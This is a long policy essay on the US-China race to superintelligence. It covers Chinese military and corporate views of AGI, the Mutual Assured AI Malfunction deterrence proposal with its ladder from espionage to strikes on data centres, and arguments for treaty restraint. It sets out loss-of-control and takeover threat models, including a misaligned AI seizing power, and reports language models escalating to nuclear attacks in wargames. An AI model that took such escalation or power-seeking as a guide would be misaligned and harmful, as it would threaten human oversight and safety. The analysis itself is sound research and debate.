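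Real wars have encouraged this practical approach. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a PLA Daily commentary in April 2026 said that AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point". Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that the newspaper urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. A country could follow that advice without trying to build anything close to superintelligence, because it concerned AI that armies were already using.

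PLA Daily has also warned against relying on AI too much. Millennium Post's *'AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield'* (2025) describes an article that argued that AI lacks self-awareness and originality, so human commanders should make the plans and AI should carry them out under supervision. This would give up some of the speed of automation, which the article apparently treated as an acceptable loss.

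Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng took general AI more seriously in their PLA Daily article of 21 January 2025. Both belong to the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They spelled out the Chinese term for AGI once and then used the English abbreviation. Their translator takes this as a sign that they meant human-level AI, not general-purpose software.

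Rong and Hu argue that AI is more than an "enabling" technology that improves existing weapons. They expect AGI to speed up scientific progress and to produce fast swarms of autonomous weapons that are hard to defend against. The best defence might then be to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas and make war more likely. They also ask whether the weaker side in such a war would have any chance to act. They conclude by telling readers to guard against an adversary's surprise strike with AGI.

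These ideas resemble Aschenbrenner's claim that a few years' lead could decide a war, but Rong and Hu differ from him on how long an advantage would last. They think AGI would be easier to use than nuclear, biological or chemical technology and especially likely to spread, so small and medium-sized countries might join a new arms race. Surprise might help an attacker a great deal, but a technology that spreads this easily is a poor basis for permanent dominance.

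Rong and Hu also doubt that AGI would make a reliable deterrent. The threat would lose much of its force if commanders kept the authority to fire, but giving AGI that authority would make human lives depend on a machine. They cite wargaming research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. They also quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying he has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent, and they insist that military AI must remain under human control.

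Their article shows that by the start of 2025 senior people at the PLA's main university were thinking about AGI as a possible revolution, and about losing control of it, but not that the PLA adopted their views. The translator found no visible follow-up, and reports that military discussion in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and using DeepSeek's models. PLA Daily's editor added a sceptical afterword, saying that people who think they have come 90% of the way to advanced AI often find they have barely passed 10%.

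### Scholars who distrust the race

Some Chinese scholars reject the comparisons on which the idea of decisive advantage often relies. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on escaping the "trap" of nuclear analogies, Su and Jia (2025) argue that people who class AI with nuclear technology as disruptive notice the similarities but miss large differences in how each works and how it affects international security. They also argue that treating the United States and China as a new version of the Cold War rivals oversimplifies the world and overlooks other countries and organisations.

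If they are right, America's brief nuclear monopoly is a poor guide to what the first owner of superintelligence could do. But someone could accept both criticisms and still think, for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, that automated AI research would give one country an enormous lead.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is more worried about superintelligence itself. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, he said that the method companies now use to instil human values, in which people rate a model's answers, would probably fail with a superintelligent system. He argued that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for humanity would require international cooperation. He would rather slow down a little and build solid foundations for safety than seek quick success and lead humanity into disaster.

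China Daily published the interview in English in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", seven months before it attacked the American proposals. The party's press will therefore print an argument for caution when a Chinese scientist makes it. Zeng's interviewer, a People's Daily commentator, criticized "some developed countries" for moving at full speed, so readers could agree with Zeng without asking whether Chinese companies should slow down too.

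The economist Di Dongsheng thinks China can win by other means. The subtitle of his *China's AI Strategy*, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", refers to Mao Zedong's plan for winning a civil war from its margins. Di expects America's AI "bubble" to burst and considers China's AI industry more resilient. His translator contrasts America's "messianic" pursuit of superintelligence with the Chinese leadership's interest in specific uses, but finds Xi's faith that AI can fix all the country's problems no less messianic. China could therefore spend too much on AI without believing that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

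### What company heads want

Chinese technology companies are much more open about their ambitions than the government is. The clearest example is a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, at the company's Apsara Conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), a commentary written that day, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reported the same event. Wu outlined his three-stage roadmap again at a conference in Wuzhen on 7 November, according to Zhang (2025), so accounts of it can easily confuse the two occasions.

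The full transcript is in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Wu said that AGI now seemed inevitable and would be only a beginning. In his first stage, AI learns from human writing and approaches the best human performance in many subjects. In the second, which he thought had already begun, it uses tools and does complex tasks for people. In the third, which he called "self-iteration", it would learn directly from the physical world and improve itself by building its own training infrastructure, refining the flow of data and upgrading its own design.

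Wu's third stage describes automated AI research, and he expected technology to advance faster than humans could imagine once AI reached it. He spoke of new medicines, materials and sources of energy, and predicted that five or six giant cloud platforms would serve the world. He did not mention a military advantage or a contest between states. He also planned to keep releasing Alibaba's Qwen models openly, so that they would become the "Android" of AI. Sharing these steps towards superintelligence would make little sense if he expected the first one to give its owner control over everyone else.

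Wu also had a commercial reason to promote superintelligence. As Alibaba's chief executive, he had to justify a plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about 52 billion dollars, on AI infrastructure over three years, which is easier when customers expect superintelligence. But the investment is real whether or not he privately believes in the third stage.

Other company heads have similar aims. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Zhang Peng of Zhipu has said his company exists to explore what AGI ultimately is. By November 2026 the discussion had moved on to self-improvement. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu is an obvious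 exception.

These companies have far less computing power than they want. At a meeting in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories had between ten and a hundred times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Liang's goal is therefore little evidence of when DeepSeek could reach it, and it does not establish what the Chinese government's strategy is.

### Is China racing?

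Most Western specialists who have examined the question think the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge found little evidence of an AGI programme directed from the top, and Chan reached a similar conclusion. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Washington mistakes many companies fighting to survive for a single state project. Alibaba released models openly to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek did so to attract researchers, and neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Beijing would probably have known more about what became China's most famous AI laboratory if it had been directing a national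 race to AGI.

Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips supports him. Graylin reports that Chinese companies needed their government's approval to buy them, and that the American commerce secretary's remarks suggested none had been sold. A government that believed a few months could decide the world's future would have allowed the purchases and built up its own industry later. The decision is better evidence than any official speech because it slowed China's own laboratories.

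The absence of a race could still be temporary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China, United States and AI Race* says China follows a different strategy "by choice or by necessity", and calls the Chinese argument against large language models self-serving. A country that cannot match America's computing power has good reason to claim that computing power matters less than adoption. If China follows this strategy mainly out of necessity, better Chinese chips could change it quickly.

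Matthew Johnson takes the opposing view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), which calls AGI a top-priority project within the party's increasingly centralised technology planning. He thinks success would close the gap with American companies and bind AGI to the party's rules. One of his examples is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, with support from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

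The institute shows that officials were willing to pay for AGI research early on, but governments fund many kinds of ambitious research without giving them priority over everything else. Rong and Hu's translator also objects that Johnson relies heavily on policy documents in which the ambiguous Chinese term more plausibly means general-purpose AI. Supporting Johnson's broader claim would require documents in which the meaning is clear, or evidence of money and chips on the scale the claim implies.

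Another version of this view, which doesn't depend on translation, is that public documents would not reveal a secret military project, so their silence about AGI is to be expected whether or not one exists. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that he has no visibility into China's defence sector. Analysts who take this possibility seriously look at spending, electricity and talent, which are harder to hide than intentions.

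Graylin writes that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers and builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. But factories and electric cars also need that electricity, and the researchers might be working on shopping software rather than advanced AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that observers who say China is catching up often mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. She notes that Chinese models consistently test months behind American ones, yet the fear of a hidden Chinese advantage persists.

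Spending on AI infrastructure suggests a more modest effort. Alibaba's plan is about $17 billion a year, and Graylin describes China's whole build-out as a fraction of America's. The Chinese government could compensate by moving chips from many companies to one project, since it can direct private firms when it considers vital interests at stake. It has already pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips, though this slows them in the short run.

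Present evidence suggests that China's companies are pursuing AGI while its government is pursuing AI adoption and self-reliance. The evidence against a state-directed race to AGI is fairly strong for civilian industry, where decisions about chips agree with published policy, but weak for the military, where outsiders can see very little. It also doesn't show what China would do if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

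### Evidence that could settle the question

A country trying to reach superintelligence first and one that mainly wants useful products would both make statements about peaceful development, have many engineers, and build models that perform well on tests. Decisions that would hinder a attempt to reach superintelligence first, or be wasteful for a country that mainly wants useful products, would be more useful evidence. The table lists the most informative of these decisions.

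| What to observe | If China is racing | If China is mainly pursuing adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of advanced chips | The state gives most of them to a few projects | Many companies and cloud services share them |
| Use of those chips | Mostly research experiments and training | Mostly serving customers |
| The strongest models | Laboratories keep them secret | Laboratories release them to gain users |
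| Leading researchers | They stop publishing and move to closed projects | They keep publishing and changing employers |
| Imports of foreign chips | The state buys all it can | The state limits purchases to help Chinese suppliers |
| Military contracts | Large orders for training general systems | Orders for drones, sensors and planning tools |

Several of these signs currently point to adoption, but some are more reliable than others. Chinese laboratories release models openly partly because they are behind and need users, so they might stop once they had a lead to protect. Closing their models would not prove there was a race, since American companies keep their best models closed for ordinary commercial reasons. A sudden move to closed models at several laboratories at once would be harder to explain commercially, particularly if their best-known researchers also stopped publishing.

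How China uses its chips is better evidence of whether it is racing than how many it has. A company that trains a model once and then rents it to factories needs most of its computing power for customers, while one trying to automate AI research needs a large and growing share for experiments that earn nothing at first. If Zhipu, a struggling business, pursued its fully self-training model with only its own resources, that would be a commercial bet by one company. But if the state gave it chips that Alibaba and Tencent wanted for their customers, that would be strong evidence that Beijing had begun to race.

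## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

A state that is behind in AI could try to catch up with the leader or to stop the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025, revised April 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten sabotage against any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, and they think the threat could deter everyone from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

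The proposal partly responds to American plans for a crash programme. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said such plans assumed a lead over China that the United States could no longer count on. He also thought a "Manhattan Project" for AI would be impossible to hide, since satellites would detect the enormous data centre and people would notice several hundred top researchers disappearing. He did not expect AI companies to stop voluntarily either, because competition leaves them little choice about how fast to go.

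### The argument in steps

The argument has five steps:

1. A state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate its rivals.
3. If it loses control, it endangers every country, including those rivals.
4. The rivals lose in both cases, so they threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds.
5. The state expects the sabotage and gives up its attempt at dominance.

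Steps 2 and 3 give a rival a reason to intervene whether or not the developer has solved the alignment problem. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation that Hendrycks directs, summarises this dilemma in much the same way. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. They add that even allies would have grounds for alarm, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

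The authors most want to deter fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". In an example Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues, a company with about 200 researchers might replace them with 100,000 world-class AI researchers, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed, and might have superintelligence a year later. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a rival might want to act when automated research begins instead of waiting for superintelligence.

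For step 2, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. *Subnuclear dominance* would let a state overpower its adversaries in most conflicts but would leave their nuclear deterrents working. A *strategic monopoly* would also let the state defeat those deterrents, for example by finding hidden submarines or shooting down nearly every missile. This is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and the prospect of it gives rivals the strongest reason to take risks.

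The paper supports step 4 with two cases from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show that fear of a rival's new weapon can make people consider extreme measures, but neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better precedent, America's efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

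Step 4 also requires rivals to believe that superintelligence would bring dominance or disaster. Few Chinese authors publicly predict lasting dominance, but the warning in *Qiushi* about human survival suggests the fear of losing control has reached the party's press. Russia might have a stronger motive for sabotage than China because it would lose less by disrupting the race. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article that shares authors with the paper, points out that Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first.

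### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment. An attacker may destroy its target, but it will then suffer unbearable losses. MAIM works mostly by *denial*, which means persuading a rival that its attempt would fail.

A simple model helps explain why punishment might not work against superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would have to be before a nuclear first strike became worthwhile:

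V = [I + (1 − p) × D] ÷ p

Here V is the value of the prize, p is the probability of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of making the attempt. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the first strike has a 50% chance of success, the prize must be worth at least 102 to justify an attack. If the chance is only 1%, the prize must be worth at least 10,000. A secure second-strike capability makes p very small, so almost no prize is worth attacking for.

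The same model assumes that the winner of a race to AGI dominates the loser in every domain. The loser would have no credible second strike, so a threat to retaliate later does not deter the winner. Whether superintelligence would neutralize a nuclear arsenal is disputed, but a state that feared it would have to act while it still could. MAIM therefore relies on the threat to sabotage a rival before it has the capability.

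| Point of comparison | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | Cities, armed forces and industry | An AI project and the equipment it depends on |
| When a state would carry it out | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival completes superintelligence |
| What it aims to prevent | The use of weapons that both sides already have | The creation of a capability that nobody has yet |
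| What triggers it | A nuclear strike, which is hard to mistake | Research progress, which is gradual and partly hidden |
| What the threatening state needs | Weapons that survive a first attack | Early warning and a way to disrupt the project |
| What stays intact afterwards | Very little | The population, both nuclear arsenals and most of the economy |

The last row describes a limited act of sabotage that does not lead to war. This would be far less terrible than nuclear retaliation, so a state might be more willing to do it, which makes the threat more believable. But the target would keep its engineers and their knowledge, and could start again. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM has a more modest aim than MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for decades. They want MAIM to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can set up a more stable system whose rules they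 can verify.

They also argue that MAIM, unlike nuclear retaliation, does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack. To be deterred from trying to build superintelligence first, a state only needs to expect that somebody will wreck the project.

Hendrycks said the acronym was mainly an allusion and that the two situations differed in many ways. Others doubt that the Cold War is a reassuring comparison. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, for example, likens the AI race to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and both crash if neither swerves.

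### The escalation ladder

An *escalation ladder* is a series of increasingly severe actions that a state can take in a confrontation. The ladder for MAIM has four main rungs:

- **Espionage** tells a state how far its rival has got.
- **Covert sabotage** delays the rival's project while concealing who is responsible.
- **Overt cyberattacks** disrupt the project openly and demonstrate that the attacker is willing to go further.
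- **Physical attacks** damage or destroy data centres, or the power stations that supply them.

The lower rungs make the threat more credible. A government might hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country because of one suspicious experiment, and its rival would know that. The government could more plausibly launch a cyberattack, which is a smaller step. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the lower rungs to express growing alarm, which would give the other side time to reconsider.

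Covert sabotage is less useful for deterrence, because a rival must know that sabotage is possible to be deterred by it. If engineers mistake the sabotage for an ordinary technical fault, they lose time, but their government receives no warning. A state does have reason to keep sabotage secret when it wants to delay its rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI entirely on their own. But Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, because states could disable a project by other means.

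### What would keep the threats from causing a war

Threats of sabotage could easily start the kind of conflict they are meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call MAIM only "potentially stable" and recommend several measures to maintain it.

The proposal first calls for states to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance. Otherwise, a government might mistake a cyberattack on one AI project for the start of a general war and respond accordingly. States would also discuss which activities they would not tolerate.

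A second measure is to improve espionage and the ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack. A state with poor intelligence might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. If it also lacked good cyber options, its only choices might be to do nothing or launch missiles.

Under the proposal, companies would also build large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to *city avoidance*, the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of population centres. The location of power stations matters too, since an attack on one that supplied both a data centre and a city could leave the city's residents without electricity. With fewer civilian casualties, the victim's government would face less pressure to retaliate.

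Greater transparency would address a different danger, that a state might attack because it assumed the worst. From outside, a data centre that runs AI for customers can look much like one that trains a dangerous new system. Inspections could help rivals tell them apart. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory to show that they had little to hide. The paper also suggests that AI systems could carry out some inspections. An AI inspector might examine a company's code on site and report only whether the company was following the rules, so the rival would not learn its commercial or military secrets.

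Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. If a country began moving its data centres into deep bunkers, a rival might conclude that it had to attack before the move was finished. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their missile defences in 1972 because each side's safety depended partly on the other remaining vulnerable.

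This last measure would be hard for Washington to accept. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants the United States to guard its algorithms and model weights closely, whereas under MAIM some exposure to other great powers is useful. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says a government that preferred MAIM to racing should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing and would not need missiles to stop it. Hendrycks similarly thinks trying to keep out a superpower's spies would take years, make American companies less competitive and reduce stability. But weaker security would also make it easier for China to steal the models, which might shrink America's lead.

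### Is this already how things stand?

The paper claims that MAIM is already the default situation between the leading AI powers, and that states should maintain it and make it safer. Each claim can be true or false independently of the other. Delaney calls them "descriptive MAIM" and "normative MAIM", and observes that responses to the paper have often confused the two.

The claim that MAIM describes how states behave is stronger in some places than in others. The paper's abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", but its executive summary says only that states are approaching such a dynamic. The TIME article predicts that it will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks was more cautious still in the interview, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet.

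The cautious version, that AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, is easier to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that these projects need huge data centres, often have weak security and depend on fragile supply chains for their chips. But this vulnerability deters a state only if the state expects an attack and changes its plans as a result. An AI company that has never considered the threat is not deterred by it.

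Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and gives his own odds for each:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

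Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a plausible argument can have an unlikely conclusion when every step has to hold. Delaney's estimate also covers cases in which China carries out sabotage, so the chance that threats alone would be enough must be lower.

The prescriptive claim could hold even if the descriptive one were false, because states that do not yet deter each other could decide to begin. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, has published a call for policymakers to implement the strategy, which would make little sense if the strategy were only a prediction of what states will do anyway.

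A state could also believe the prediction but reject the advice. Delaney explains that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how acceptable a future shared with China is. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of escalation, while someone who expects American researchers to solve it quickly has less reason to risk a war for a delay.

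Rendall and colleagues cite critics of the strategy from RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether states could see enough of each other's progress for deterrence to work.

### How deterrence fits with the rest of the strategy

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Deterrence would not work well on them, since some do not care about their own survival and few have an AI project to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose tracking advanced chips much as governments track uranium, preventing the theft of model weights, and requiring safeguards against misuse. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate on this.

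Protecting weights from terrorists while leaving projects open to rival governments is difficult, though possible in principle, because a superpower's intelligence service has far more resources than a terrorist group. But once a government has stolen a model, its rivals must rely on that government to keep the model secure.

Under the third part, *competitiveness*, countries would use AI in their armed forces and economies, make advanced chips at home, write laws for AI agents and manage the disruption from automation. The most urgent problem for the United States is its dependence on chips from Taiwan. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that many forecasters saw at least a 20% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan this decade, which could eliminate America's advantage in computing power.

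Hendrycks thinks rivals can compete hard without trying to dominate each other. The United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals after both had nuclear weapons, but later stopped seeking a nuclear monopoly. He suggests that today's powers could similarly compete over robots, drones and chips while agreeing that nobody may rush to build superintelligence.

This works better for robots and drones than for chips. A country can fill its factories with robots without coming much closer to superintelligence, but the chips that run useful AI services can also run automated AI research. Domestic chip factories would protect the United States against a crisis over Taiwan. But Hendrycks and Khoja count fragile supply chains among the reasons sabotage is feasible, so these factories would also remove one way to stop an American superintelligence project and could make the country harder to deter.

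The TIME article makes the conflict more obvious by saying that MAIM is designed to "maintain strategic advantage", among other aims. In the paper, the threat applies equally to every state, so America would have to accept that China could stop an American project. A Chinese official who read the article might reasonably suspect that Washington wanted the power to stop China's AI projects without letting China stop America's. The leading state can combine competition with deterrence only if it is prepared to leave its most dangerous research vulnerable to sabotage by its rivals.

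### Less trust than a treaty, but not none

A treaty to stop superintelligence would require each state to believe that the others were complying, whereas the simplest form of MAIM requires no agreement. Each state relies on its own spies to discover a dangerous project and on its own ability to disrupt it, so it can act even if a rival lies about its intentions. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection that governments would be too tempted to break a treaty, because a government that expected sabotage would have less to gain from cheating.

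MAIM still requires some trust. A state will stop its project only if it believes that stopping will prevent the attack, and that its rival will not use the pause to get ahead. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He expects that if China were worried enough to use sabotage, it would also accept limits on itself in exchange for an American slowdown. The two countries would then, in effect, be negotiating an agreement.

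Hendrycks and Khoja welcome this development. They call the tools of MAIM the "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, and argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to accept inspections, since a country is less likely to have its data centres attacked if it can prove they are harmless. Inspections could then gradually replace some of the spying, and agreed limits could replace some of the threats.

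The proposal is not necessarily meant to forbid superintelligence for ever. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states might eventually permit it under more agreeable conditions, such as a multilateral project with a clear plan for sharing the benefits, though he expected that to come much later.

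## The case for agreed restraint, and how far talks have got

Two rival states could agree not to build superintelligence if each concluded that a race would make its own country less safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for such an agreement. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the beliefs of those who want the United States to race, and tries to show that these beliefs are reasons not to race.

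Two of those beliefs matter most. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments are fairly rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

A Chinese government that held both beliefs would have the motive for sabotage that MAIM relies on. It might gamble that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on some data centres would lead only to a limited war, though it would not want a nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the players who were behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

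The United States could avoid this danger if China did not realise what was at stake, if America could hide its project, or if China expected to win anyway, but none of these helps the case for racing. If China did not realise the stakes, it would not be racing towards superintelligence, so America could take its time. Hiding the project would be very hard, as Hendrycks also believes. And China would expect to win only if the race were close, in which case America would have no lead to use for safety work. Better security does not solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up, and if they can't, force may be China's only way to stop the American project.

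Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

If the United States avoided war and won the AI race, it would still have to control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. Such an advantage would also probably require the very fast progress that makes control hardest.

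Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would threaten American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or one part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country that it gave America over China, making a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitutional tradition to prevent this. Katzke and Futerman reply that the tradition works by dividing power, and that nobody knows how Congress or the courts could restrain the people in charge of such a system. Its designers might teach it to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a soldier should, but working out how would take time and public debate, which a fast, secret project would not allow.

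This argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who accepts all its premises. It is weaker against officials who only want America to keep a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman agree does not require a race to superintelligence. It may also fail to persuade Trump, who expects the advantage but dismisses the danger. To persuade him, the argument would have to rest on the risk of war or on what a future president might do with the technology.

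### Why solving alignment would not make racing safe

Supporters of a race often answer that researchers will solve the alignment problem along the way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, list five catastrophes that AI could cause:

- a misaligned AI takes power for itself;
- a person or group uses an obedient AI to take power;
- a state starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI;
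- a succession of smaller disruptions overwhelms society's institutions;
- people hand more and more decisions to AI, because anyone who refuses falls behind, until humans no longer control the outcome.

Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. The others could happen with AI that did exactly what its owners wanted, and some might happen years after the first AGI appeared. Preventing them depends largely on laws, international agreements and changes in institutions. Faster AI research would not speed these up much, because parliaments need time to debate laws however quickly the models improve.

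Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that alignment research would go well during a race. They use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays below the limit of what it can handle safely. Tests can warn developers that they are about to cross that limit, but a warning is useful only if they can stop, and a race makes stopping harder. If a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would also have half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it in their work, before the next one replaced it.

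The usual objection to slowing AI development is that it would also slow alignment research, which needs powerful AI both to study and to help do the research. This is partly right. AI systems might do in a month research that now takes people several years, and the number of them working on safety would then matter more than calendar time. But a country in a close race would be tempted to assign nearly all of them to making AI more capable.

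### What an agreement would have to achieve

Katzke and Futerman think informed governments would be in a trust game, where each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. One of their examples shows why a government might still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, and care only about survival, building it looks safer. An agreement that convinced them the chance of China building it was below 10% would make restraint look safer.

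Inspections therefore only have to make cheating unlikely enough that holding back is the safer choice, even if they miss some violations. Katzke and Futerman add that the worse a race looks to both sides, the more uncertainty each can tolerate about the other.

Proposals differ in how much states would have to give up. The most demanding is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of AI training runs and banned research towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman prefer a narrower treaty covering only projects at the frontier of general AI, with separate agreements for autonomous drones, cyber operations and bioweapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states could begin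 with common safety rules and later agree not to build AGI if the risks seemed too high. Other writers want to put the most advanced research into a single international project.

| Proposal | What each state gives up | What it keeps | How others could catch cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Today's AI applications | They track AI chips, check how owners use them and monitor research |
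| The treaty that Katzke and Futerman propose | Projects to build superintelligence | Most commercial AI and narrower military systems | Satellites watch data centres, while auditors and whistleblowers report from inside |
| Common safety rules, as in *Against racing to AGI* | The freedom to skip safety measures | The right to build more capable AI | Testers look for dangerous capabilities |
| A single international project | National projects at the frontier | A share in the joint project | Inspectors look for frontier research anywhere else |

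Rendall and colleagues also count two 2026 publications among the calls for international limits or a moratorium: *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, and William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought.

Common safety rules would be the easiest to accept, because neither country would have to stop. For the same reason, they would do little to ease the fear that a rival might gain a decisive advantage. MIRI's draft addresses that fear directly, but MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

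Limits on computing power would also weaken with time. Better algorithms let developers get the same results from fewer chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect that people could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits or also restrict research, as MIRI proposes. An agreement on large data centres would therefore gain time, perhaps many years, but would not be a permanent solution.

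Nobody has a convincing plan for punishing a state that cheats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think such threats would seldom be necessary, because a state that understood the dangers would not want to restart the race. That is plausible for a government that shares their view of the dangers, but a treaty would also have to survive later governments that might not.

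### Why states resist inspection

Arms races are expensive, yet states rarely agree to stop them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman summarise, that the obstacle is inspection. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, or neither side will trust the agreement. But if they reveal so much that the inspected country becomes less secure, it may prefer to pay for the arms race. Often no level of inspection avoids both problems.

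Iraq shows why governments worry that inspections could be used for spying. During the 1990s, American intelligence services used United Nations weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

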